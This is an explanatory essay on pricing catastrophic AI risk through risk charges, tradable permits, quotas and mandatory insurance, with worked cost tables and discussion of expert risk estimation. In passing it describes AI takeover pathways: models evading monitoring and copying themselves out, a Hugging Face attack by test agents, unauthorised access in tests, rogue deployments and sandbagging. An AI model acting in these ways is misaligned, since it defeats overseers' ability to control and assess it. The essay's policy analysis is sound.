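# Taxes, tradable permits and mandatory insurance as ways to price catastrophic AI risk

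## What it means to put a price on catastrophic AI risk

Pricing catastrophic AI risk means making frontier developers pay in proportion to the danger they create. These are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or, at the extreme, human extinction. Governments already charge for some harmful by-products of industry, the best known being carbon dioxide. Economists, lawyers and insurers are now asking whether the same tools would work for a catastrophe that has not yet happened and might leave no survivors. A simpler alternative is to limit the risk each developer may create and punish those that exceed the limit.

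### A cost that falls on other people

The case for pricing catastrophic AI risk starts from the idea of an externality, a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains this with the textbook example of pollution. A factory owner weighs costs against sales but has no reason to count the neighbours' medical bills, or the losses of a hotel whose guests dislike smoke. The owner therefore produces more smoke than if they had to bear all the costs. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters an amount equal to the harm they do to others. The tax adds the neighbours' losses to the owner's costs, and the owner can decide whether to fit a filter, burn a cleaner fuel or make less. A risk charge applies Pigou's idea to catastrophe. It equals the expected harm to others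 (the size of the harm times its probability) from an additional unit of risk.

Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties can sometimes settle the matter without the state. A landlord can pay the polluter to cut the smoke, and come out ahead if cleaner air raises the rents by more than the payment. Helbling explains that such bargains need clear property rights, cheap negotiation and no great gap in what the two sides know. Catastrophic AI risk meets none of these conditions, because it affects everyone alive, nobody owns a right to safety that they could sell, and a developer knows far more about its models than the public does.

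Unlike a factory owner, who can live upwind of the smoke, an AI developer's staff and shareholders would die in an extinction along with everyone else. That self-interest may not be enough to replace a tax. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing through the "takeoff", the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds, and each also wants the commercial prize for arriving early. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when they race. A charge covering only the losses each developer inflicts on its rivals would make it count those losses as well as its own, lowering the chance to 33 percent. A common speed limit, chosen to serve the developers' joint interest, lowers it to 6 percent, but if only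 one developer keeps to that limit, the chance is 57 percent.

Gan assumes the 75 percent figure, and the other numbers depend on it. The model counts only what the developers themselves stand to lose and ignores the rest of humanity, so the true externality is larger than the one Gan measures. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way. It therefore cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and making it worse deters nobody. That result depends heavily on the symmetry, and the developers in Gan's model do respond to danger. Still, both models give little support to the expectation that fear of a shared disaster will slow the race enough.

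### Budgets and quotas

Before a society can ration catastrophic AI risk, it needs to set a risk budget, which is the total probability of catastrophe it will tolerate from all developers together over a stated period. The term is also used within single organisations. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring the risk of AI systems, defines the budget as the sum of the allowances for data, hardware and models, and treats a system as acceptable while its total risk stays within that sum. A society's budget is divided among companies. A per-firm quota is a fixed, non-tradable limit on the risk one developer may create.

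Other industries have long used figures of this kind. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require certain precautions once a model can do some dangerous thing. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't include a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of the companies' own safety policies, found no provider that stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity.

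The most concrete proposal for a quota dates from August 2026. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways of pacing AI development. A group of AI forecasters responded with four options for domestic regulation in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Three of them limit computing power or the use of AI in AI research. The fourth limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would hold every company to a maximum, such as "less than 1% existential risk per month". The group considers this option the best in principle but among the hardest to run well.

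The AI Futures Project bases the figure on a few judgments. It estimates that a takeoff at full speed would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover (the source of Gan's number). With the regime in place, it supposes, the United States could lower that chance to around 40 percent while staying ahead of China. Spread over three companies, 40 percent comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month. If the period is 18 months, the three companies together run the monthly risk 54 times, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 to the power of 54, or about 58 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project offers these numbers only as an illustration and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of keeping AI under control. It would also set the monthly maximum somewhat higher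 than the average, since the early months are probably safer than the late ones.

Under a monthly ceiling per company, the total risk still depends on how many companies there are and how long the takeoff lasts. If a fourth company enters and uses its full 1 percent, the risk over 18 months rises from 42 to 52 percent. If there are still three companies but the regime stretches the takeoff to 30 months, as it is meant to, the total risk is 60 percent. A government that wanted to keep to a risk budget would have to recompute the quotas whenever the number of developers or the expected length of the takeoff changed.

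The group itself calls its threshold of one percent a month "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as wanting proof that companies can bring the annual risk of losing control down to one in a hundred million. One percent a month compounds to about 11 percent a year, roughly eleven million times Russell's limit. The forecasters ask what one country could achieve without losing its lead, while Russell asks what risk the public should have to put up with. No pricing scheme can settle that disagreement, because the risk budget is a political choice and a price is a way of meeting it.

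### Why equal quotas cost more than they need to

Suppose that society has set a risk budget. Economists object that equal quotas waste money, and a small example with invented figures shows how. One risk unit is a one-in-a-million chance per year of the catastrophe in question. (Russell's standard is a hundredth of a unit, and the 1 percent monthly cap is about 114,000 units.) Developers A and B each create 10 units, and their combined budget is 10, so together they must cut 10.

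A developer's marginal cost of risk reduction is what it costs to lower its risk by one more unit. This normally rises as the developer cuts more risk, because a sensible company takes the cheapest precautions first. It is $0.4bn times the number of units already cut for A, and $1.6bn times that number for B. B's cost might be higher because, for instance, it built its products around a design that is hard to monitor. Each developer's total cost is the area under its marginal cost line, which is $0.2bn times the square of the units cut for A and $0.8bn times the square for B.

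| Units cut | A's cost | B's cost | Total | A's marginal cost | B's marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5, B 5 (equal quotas) | $5.0bn | $20.0bn | $25bn | $2.0bn | $8.0bn |
| A 6, B 4 | $7.2bn | $12.8bn | $20bn | $2.4bn | $6.4bn |
| A 7, B 3 | $9.8bn | $7.2bn | $17bn | $2.8bn | $4.8bn |
| A 8, B 2 | $12.8bn | $3.2bn | $16bn | $3.2bn | $3.2bn |
| A 9, B 1 | $16.2bn | $0.8bn | $17bn | $3.6bn | $1.6bn |

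Every row meets the budget. Under equal quotas, B's marginal cost is $8bn a unit and A's is $2bn, so moving work from B to A lowers the total cost. The saving from each move shrinks until the two marginal costs meet at $3.2bn, and moving more work after that raises the total. The cheapest split costs $16bn, 36 percent less than the $25bn under equal quotas, for the same safety.

A regulator that knew both companies' cost schedules could order A to cut 8 units and B to cut 2. But it will not know them, and the companies have every incentive to exaggerate their costs. A price can produce the same split without either company disclosing its costs. If the regulator charges $3.2bn for each remaining unit, each company will cut as long as cutting is cheaper than paying, so A will cut 8 and B will cut 2. Trade in permits would lead to the same split. The regulator still needs some idea of the costs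 to guess which price will bring the total down to 10.

A price also gives developers a reason to reduce risk below the level a quota would require. With a ceiling of 5 units, a developer that has reached 5 gains nothing from reaching 4, while under the charge it would save $3.2bn. The AI Futures Project's cap has part of this advantage. Because it limits a company's risk rather than its computing power, the company has a reason to adopt algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. The cap lets the company choose how to limit its risk, and a price would also let it choose how much risk to take.

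The saving depends on how much the developers' costs differ. If B's costs were only twice A's, it would drop to 11 percent, and if their costs were equal, there would be no saving. The best-known real test, the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, gives qualified support. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, judge that the market performed well, but they attribute a substantial part of its cost-effectiveness to the earlier deregulation of the railroads, which nobody had planned as environmental policy.

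Critics of corrective taxes also object on moral grounds that a tax prices harmful conduct without forbidding it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports their concern that a firm may treat the tax as a fee and carry on for as long as the business stays profitable. In the example, B does this and keeps 8 units of risk, where a quota would have allowed it 5. This would matter to the people who live next to B if the harm were smoke, but it matters much less for extinction, because everyone faces the same 10 units whichever company creates them. This reply assumes that a unit from A equals a unit from B, and therefore that someone has measured both correctly.

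### The instruments

The instruments differ in when the developer pays and who sets the price. Most collect money before anything goes wrong. A risk charge is a tax on each unit of estimated risk, at a rate set by the state. With tradable permits, the state caps total risk, developers buy and sell the right to create a unit of it, and the market sets the price. Permits can also cover other quantities. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would issue permits for compute, the processing power used for training, and require more of them from developers with weaker safeguards. The group behind the 1 percent cap also includes permits in a longer scenario for an international agreement. In the passage that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reproduces, countries cap their production of computing hardware and robots and sell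 the permits to the highest bidder.

Compulsory insurance requires a developer to insure its liability, up to a stated limit, as a condition of operating, and the insurer sets the premium. The insurer could be an outside company or, as *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes, a mutual that puts the frontier companies' own money at risk. A catastrophe bond pays investors for agreeing to lose some or all of their principal to the protected party if a defined disaster occurs. The price is the return they demand. A compensation fund collects levies from the industry, usually at a rate the state sets, and holds the money for future victims.

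Under liability alone, a court decides after harm occurs whether the developer must pay and how much. The prospect of that judgment is supposed to act as a price in advance.

### What a price needs in order to work

Taxes, tradable permits and mandatory insurance all depend, to different degrees, on whether someone can measure the quantity being priced, whether the payer can pay, and whether the harm can be expressed in money.

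Carbon markets had the advantage of pricing a gas that engineers can measure at the smokestack. Compute is almost as easy to measure, since cloud companies already log it and bill for it by the hour, but Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm". A regulator may therefore have to choose between a rough estimate of harm and an accurate measure of compute. The absence of past catastrophes does not by itself rule out an estimate. For years the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It is less clear whether such an estimate would be good enough to use for charging a company.

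Ability to pay is mainly a problem for instruments that charge firms after a disaster. A firm that cannot pay more than it owns has too little reason to prevent harms larger than its assets, which lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem. Insurance can increase the amount available to pay for harm, but only up to a limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurance markets without exceeding their capacity. Private insurers can hardly cover some larger disasters, including the collapse of critical infrastructure.

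Critics of the whole approach deny the last condition. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds can all help the victims, but only because someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for an existential harm, so *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, concludes that the only instrument left is regulation in advance, through licences, independent testing and the power to call a halt. This argument is hard to answer when applied to compensation, but weaker against a price meant to change behaviour. The $3.2bn in the example compensated no one, and it was calculated from the budget and the developers' costs without valuing human life. But if the charge is to equal the harm, as Pigou wanted, somebody has to put a sum on the death of everyone and multiply it by a probability on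 which experts disagree widely.

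## Estimating the risk that would be charged or traded

The example above assumed that developers A and B each created 10 risk units. To tax A, or tell it how many permits to hold, a regulator would need an estimate of the risk that A in particular creates. No instrument can measure that risk directly, so somebody has to build the estimate from smaller ones.

### From an event to a probability

Assessors first have to define the event whose probability they are estimating. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI a little more power, so it is hard to say when the takeover becomes irreversible. More than a billion deaths would be a clear marker, but governments might have lost the power to intervene well before then. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, leaves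 time to act but is harder to agree on. The choice affects the price of the risk, because the earlier event is more likely. The group would like regulators to set limits on the risk of several events, from catastrophe up to extinction.

The next job is to list the pathways to the event and split each into steps. Engineers work backwards from the disaster to the combinations of failures that would cause it (a fault tree), or forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences (an event tree). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. It defines risk as the product of how often a sequence of events starts, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. For deliberate attacks, it sorts the pathways by attacker, target and method. Its cyber example yields 560 combinations, and it keeps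 only the plausible and representative ones.

Analysts have to use judgment in deciding how finely to split a pathway. Experts find a narrow step easier to estimate, and a laboratory test is more likely to provide evidence about it. But every split leaves out routes that an expert's overall judgment would have included. Two experts may also assume different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, in which case the combined figure describes no event that could happen.

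Assessors then need a probability for each step. Where records exist, they can start from past frequencies. Elsewhere they have to ask experts, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this as a precedent for AI. Murray and colleagues have experts estimate alone, discuss their differences, and then estimate again. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the true value lies within that range.

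Assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps. As an invented example, suppose that in a given year there is a 1 in 100 chance that one of A's models tries to escape human control, a 1 in 10 chance that such a model evades monitoring, a 1 in 10 chance that it then copies itself to outside computers, and a 1 in 100 chance that it then causes the catastrophe. The product is one in a million, or one risk unit. Assessors must estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. A model that can fool its monitors is probably also good at copying itself to outside computers, so assessors who ignore this will underestimate the risk. If A's models could cause the catastrophe through several separate pathways, assessors can add the results for each, as long as the probabilities are small.

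Multiplying the estimates also compounds their errors. If each of the four estimates is three times too low, the calculated risk is 81 times too low. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but experts who share a mistaken assumption will tend to err in the same direction. Modellers therefore run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each step from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible risks. Bayesian statistics offers a formal way to revise the experts' initial beliefs when new evidence arrives, such as a test of a new model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) presents it as the natural framework for AI.

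### A published model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest published attempts to estimate a risk from AI. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, it first estimates the annual losses in dollars without AI, and then how the numbers of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage would change if the attackers had an AI able to solve test problems of a given difficulty.

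Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a rationale. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

The AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing, and lowered them in the other two. The team explains the decreases partly by suggesting that current tools might get in a skilled attacker's way, and partly by noting that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled down the average. In the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the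 humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 percent. After the model multiplied the estimates together, the added risk could be more than ten times larger with the humans' estimates than with the simulated experts'.

The human estimates also had a long tail, with at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes falling below the mean. A charge equal to expected harm would be based on that mean, so the developer's bill would depend mostly on the worst few outcomes, which the experts knew least about.

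Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and setting a charge is such a decision. Some evidence suggests that the method catches gross errors. While developing it, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities that it sent to an expert for review, and he objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and his field has a long record of incidents, which catastrophe lacks. Loss of control doesn't even have a baseline, because the danger does not exist without AI. Work on pandemics comes closer to estimating the quantity needed for a risk charge. Murray and colleagues describe estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead of how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic if, for instance, AI raised the share of science students able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. These estimates are conditional,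 so somebody still has to establish that the AI has that effect.

### What experts and companies now report

Few people put numbers on the whole risk, and those who do mean different things by them. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent refers to a takeoff at full speed. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, considers a similar case. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Both figures amount to hundreds of thousands of risk units. Christiano thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

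The two estimates are close, but both come from what Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes as a small world, with many premises that are still hotly contested. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected people would be. Neither estimate can be used directly to set a charge, because both describe what the whole industry might do over some years, while a charge requires an estimate of the risk from one company over the coming month or year.

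Reports on individual companies mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether they had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly could have started small ones but could not have made them highly robust. The AI Futures Project complains that the report contains no quantitative estimates of risk, which the Project's own scheme would require.

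Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on similar claims: expected harm from known misalignment is "low", a severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and certain harms are "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The Japanese trade publication ITmedia reported that Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" (*Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*). Under a risk charge, someone would have to decide whether that change should double Anthropic's bill or multiply it by a hundred.

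METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the automation of AI research, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR did publish a numerical estimate that autumn, but for the speed of progress. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Assessors could use that figure to help estimate the risk of catastrophe, but the calculation would involve many other uncertain steps.

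### Assessors inside the companies

The AI Futures Project's outside assessors, each with the access of an employee at the frontier companies, would have to estimate the risk that a company's operations create over a specific future period. The regulator would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company so that none could lobby to have its harshest assessor count for less.

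Assessors have to estimate the risk before any failure occurs, because nobody can learn from a first failure if it is unrecoverable. During a takeoff, a company's models might also change greatly within a month, so assessors would have to judge its plans as well as its products. For example, they would have to consider what the company will do if a training run turns out more capable than expected, and whether its managers would really follow the plan.

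Using a fixed period makes the risk easier to estimate but leaves some of it out. If a developer's model is stolen in March, for example, the thief may not become dangerous until a year later. The AI Futures Project concedes that short-term assessments price such effects badly, and that they may reward measures against near-term danger while neglecting long-run safety research. A regulator could partly correct this by charging for all the future risk that a month's work adds, but assessors would find that even harder to estimate.

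Parts of the scheme already exist on a voluntary basis. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast its research was accelerating, and Mother Jones reports that six METR staff will receive "employee-like" access. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published study as proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing that evidence is.

### What disagreement does to the bill

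Assessors with full access would still disagree. Suppose one puts A's risk at one in a million per year (1 unit) and another at one in 1,000 (1,000 units). The arithmetic mean is about 500 units, and the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, is about 32. In a permit market, A would need about 500 permits under the first method and 32 under the second. At $3.2bn a unit, A would owe $1.6 trillion or about $101bn. That rate came from an example with a budget of only 10 units, so the sums are not realistic, but the sixteenfold difference would be the same at any rate.

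There is a good argument for the arithmetic mean. If each assessor is equally likely to be right, A's expected harm is the arithmetic mean of their two estimates, and Pigou wanted to charge for expected harm. Murray and colleagues in effect use the arithmetic mean when they draw equally from every expert's estimates, and a "weighted average" is ordinarily arithmetic too. The geometric mean makes more sense if both assessors are measuring the same thing and each is wrong by some multiple, as happens when people multiply uncertain estimates for a series of steps.

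The choice also determines which kind of bad assessor does more damage. With three assessors the figures are as follows.

| Estimates (risk units) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000, 1,000 and 1 | 667 | 100 |
| 1, 1 and 1,000 | 334 | 10 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

If three assessors agree that the risk is high and a developer persuades one of them to cut its estimate a thousandfold, the developer's bill falls by a third under the arithmetic mean and by 90 percent under the geometric mean. If all three agree that the risk is low and one then raises its estimate a thousandfold, the bill is multiplied by 334 under the arithmetic mean and by 10 under the geometric mean. The median would ignore the assessor who disagrees in both cases, even if that assessor is right. A regulator would have to choose the rule before the estimates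 are in, because afterwards everyone can see whom each rule favours.

### Checking forecasts of an event that happens once

Weather forecasters improve because it rains on some days and not on others. Over many days, anyone can check whether it rained on 70 percent of the days they gave a 70 percent chance. Estimates of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe cannot be checked this way. Suppose one assessor puts the annual risk at one in a million and another puts it at one in 1,000. The first expects a year without a catastrophe with a probability of 99.9999 percent, and the second with a probability of 99.9 percent. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

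Very high estimates are easier to test. If the risk is negligible, surviving a full-speed takeoff is about four times as likely as it would be if the risk were 75 percent, as the AI Futures Project estimates. But there would be only one such trial, and after a bad result it would be too late to correct what anyone had been charged.

Assessors can, however, forecast precursors, the smaller events that would come before a catastrophe. Christiano believes that the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main difference, in his view, was that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim for full control. In the four-step pathway above, evidence that models evade monitoring one time in three rather than one in ten would raise the result from 1 unit to about 3.3. Assessors could forecast how many evasions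 a company will have next quarter, and the regulator could give more weight to the assessors with the best records. The regulator would still have to assume that people who are good at predicting evasions are also good at estimating the last step, which nobody has seen.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult it is to count precursors. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a group of transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests that the same partner had built, with the same mistaken connection to the internet,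 so dividing four by 481 million would not reliably estimate how often models would break out elsewhere. And if a company's charge rose with every incident it found, it would have less reason to launch a second search.

### Gaming the tests and choosing the assessor

At a price of $3.2bn per unit of risk, a developer would gain more from persuading its assessors to lower their estimate by one unit than from taking many real precautions. The AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on the assessment process and admits that it would be hard to build an institution able to resist that pressure.

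A developer could cheat by training a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. The group thinks that auditors could usually detect this. They could train the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability. They could also have AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to fail. Some of the tests should also be private, so that developers cannot prepare for them. A model may also behave differently during tests without its developer intending it to. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

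A developer that can choose who examines it may get a low risk estimate without cheating. Several American proposals would have developers hire private verifiers licensed by the state, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares such verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the firms whose securities they rated. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around until it finds one that is. Supporters reply that the state could withdraw the licences of lax verifiers. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers would have little need for them. He would give the job to insurers, who lose money when they underestimate a risk. He concedes that for the most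 extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the losses would exceed anything it could pay. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their assessments and to be liable for false ones.

Depending on the companies it assesses can lead an assessor to soften its report, even when it takes no side. In its study of early 2026, METR let each company withdraw without a public announcement and redact private information about itself. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its work relies on good relations with the companies. Later reviews had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though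 it redacted nothing. For the review in November, Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

If assessors had a legal right of access, companies could no longer withdraw. The regulator could also assign assessors to companies at random, pay them from a common levy and publish each estimate separately, so that a consistently lenient assessor would stand out. These measures would not prove that the strict assessors were right. The AI Futures Project also warns that a government could pressure assessors to punish a company it dislikes. A limit on computing power is less open to this abuse, because it is easier to check whether it has been applied equally.

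### Measuring something else instead

These difficulties are a reason to charge for something simpler than the risk itself, such as the compute used for training, an index of what a model can do, or a rating of the developer's safeguards.

| Stand-in | How well outsiders can verify it | How closely it follows risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Well, from records of hardware and use | Loosely, and less so as algorithms improve |
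| Capability index | Fairly well, with access to internal models and private tests | More closely, but it leaves out safeguards and users |
| Safeguards rating | Poorly, since it needs inside access and judgment | Closely for the part of risk that precautions control, but it leaves out how dangerous the model is |

A regulator can estimate compute before training and verify it afterwards, but there is no agreed standard for what to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that most estimates include only the final main training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts later work such as fine-tuning. The article also cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model of given ability would need a sixteenth of the compute after three years, so a fixed charge per unit of compute would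 come to a sixteenth as much for a model that was just as dangerous. The article recommends using compute as a filter to trigger closer scrutiny, which is much less demanding than using it to set a charge.

An index of capabilities would reflect those better algorithms. The AI Futures Project suggests one like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, but would prefer one that gives more weight to risky abilities. However, tests become less informative as models approach full marks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. A point on an index also doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of risk. The regulator would have to decide how many risk units each point adds, which would require the expert judgments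 that the index was supposed to avoid.

Insurers have long used ratings of safeguards, such as grades for a town's fire protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar rating schedule for AI agents, along with test scores as "quasi-actuarial" data, because the technology changes too fast for past losses to be a reliable guide. A rating would reward a developer for better monitoring, which a charge on compute alone would not. Christoph's plan to require more compute permits from developers with weaker safeguards combines compute, the easiest of the three quantities to verify, with safeguard quality, the hardest. Developers would have much more reason to dispute their rating than their compute.

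## How large a charge on extinction risk would be

Even if assessors agree on how many units of risk a developer creates, the regulator still has to set the price of a unit. Under Pigou's rule, that price is the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, multiplied by the probability that the unit adds. Extinction would destroy at least the lives of everyone now alive, and governments have long put a price on small risks to life.

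### From the value of a life to the price of a unit

American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money people give up for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10m to save one life on average. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, explains that US agencies infer these sums mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8m, within a range of about $7m to $16.5m.

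If a life is valued at $10m, a one-in-a-million chance of death costs each person $10. Across about 340 million Americans, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction therefore costs $3.4bn. A 1 percent risk costs $34 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. The low and high ends of the Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life would give $2.4bn and $5.6bn for a one-in-a-million risk.

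The $3.4bn charge is close to the $3.2bn price in the example of developers A and B only by coincidence, because the $3.2bn depended on the companies' costs and the $3.4bn does not. If the regulator charged $3.4bn, A would cut 8.5 units of risk and B about 2.1, leaving 9.4 between them. Nobody would need to choose a risk budget first, because the charge and the companies' costs would together determine how much risk remains.

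Shulman and Thornley count only Americans in their main calculation, but they see a case for counting everyone, as the Biden administration did when it priced the harm from carbon dioxide. People in poor countries pay less for safety because they have less to spend. A value of $10m for an American life is about 118 times American output per head. If the value of a life rises in proportion to income, the same ratio gives about $1.6m for the average person alive. Applied to world output of roughly $110 trillion a year, it gives a total of $13 quadrillion, or $13bn a unit. Many people find it offensive to value an American at six times the average human being. Such a ranking usually risks steering hazards towards the poor. That cannot happen with a risk that everyone shares equally, but the ranking still lowers the total. At $10m for each of 8.2 billion people, a unit would cost $82bn.

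### What developers could pay

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion was reported from unnamed sources (Axios 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), and Anthropic's revenue run rate of more than $65 billion was reported from a single source (Reuters 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Both figures are unconfirmed, and both are annual rates of revenue, not profit, but they are good enough for a rough comparison.

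| Whose lives count | Charge per unit | Charge for a 1 percent risk | Units that $70bn would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, at $10m each | $3.4bn | $34 trillion | 21 |
| Everyone, adjusted for income | $13bn | $130 trillion | 5 |
| Everyone, at $10m each | $82bn | $820 trillion | 0.9 |

Even on the narrowest count, the charge on an annual risk of 21 units, or about 2 in 100,000, would equal all of OpenAI's reported revenue. A company that met Stuart Russell's standard of one in a hundred million a year would owe $34m, about 0.05 percent of that revenue. A company at the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1 percent a month would owe $34 trillion every month. The charge would therefore be a minor expense for the first company and would bankrupt the second. Assessors' risk estimates differ enough to put the same company in either position.

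### A price for dangerous virus research

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) proposed much the same calculation for laboratories in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*. In 2012, research groups published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Supporters expected the work to help with surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared it could cause a pandemic through an accident or terrorism. The US government paused funding for such research and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

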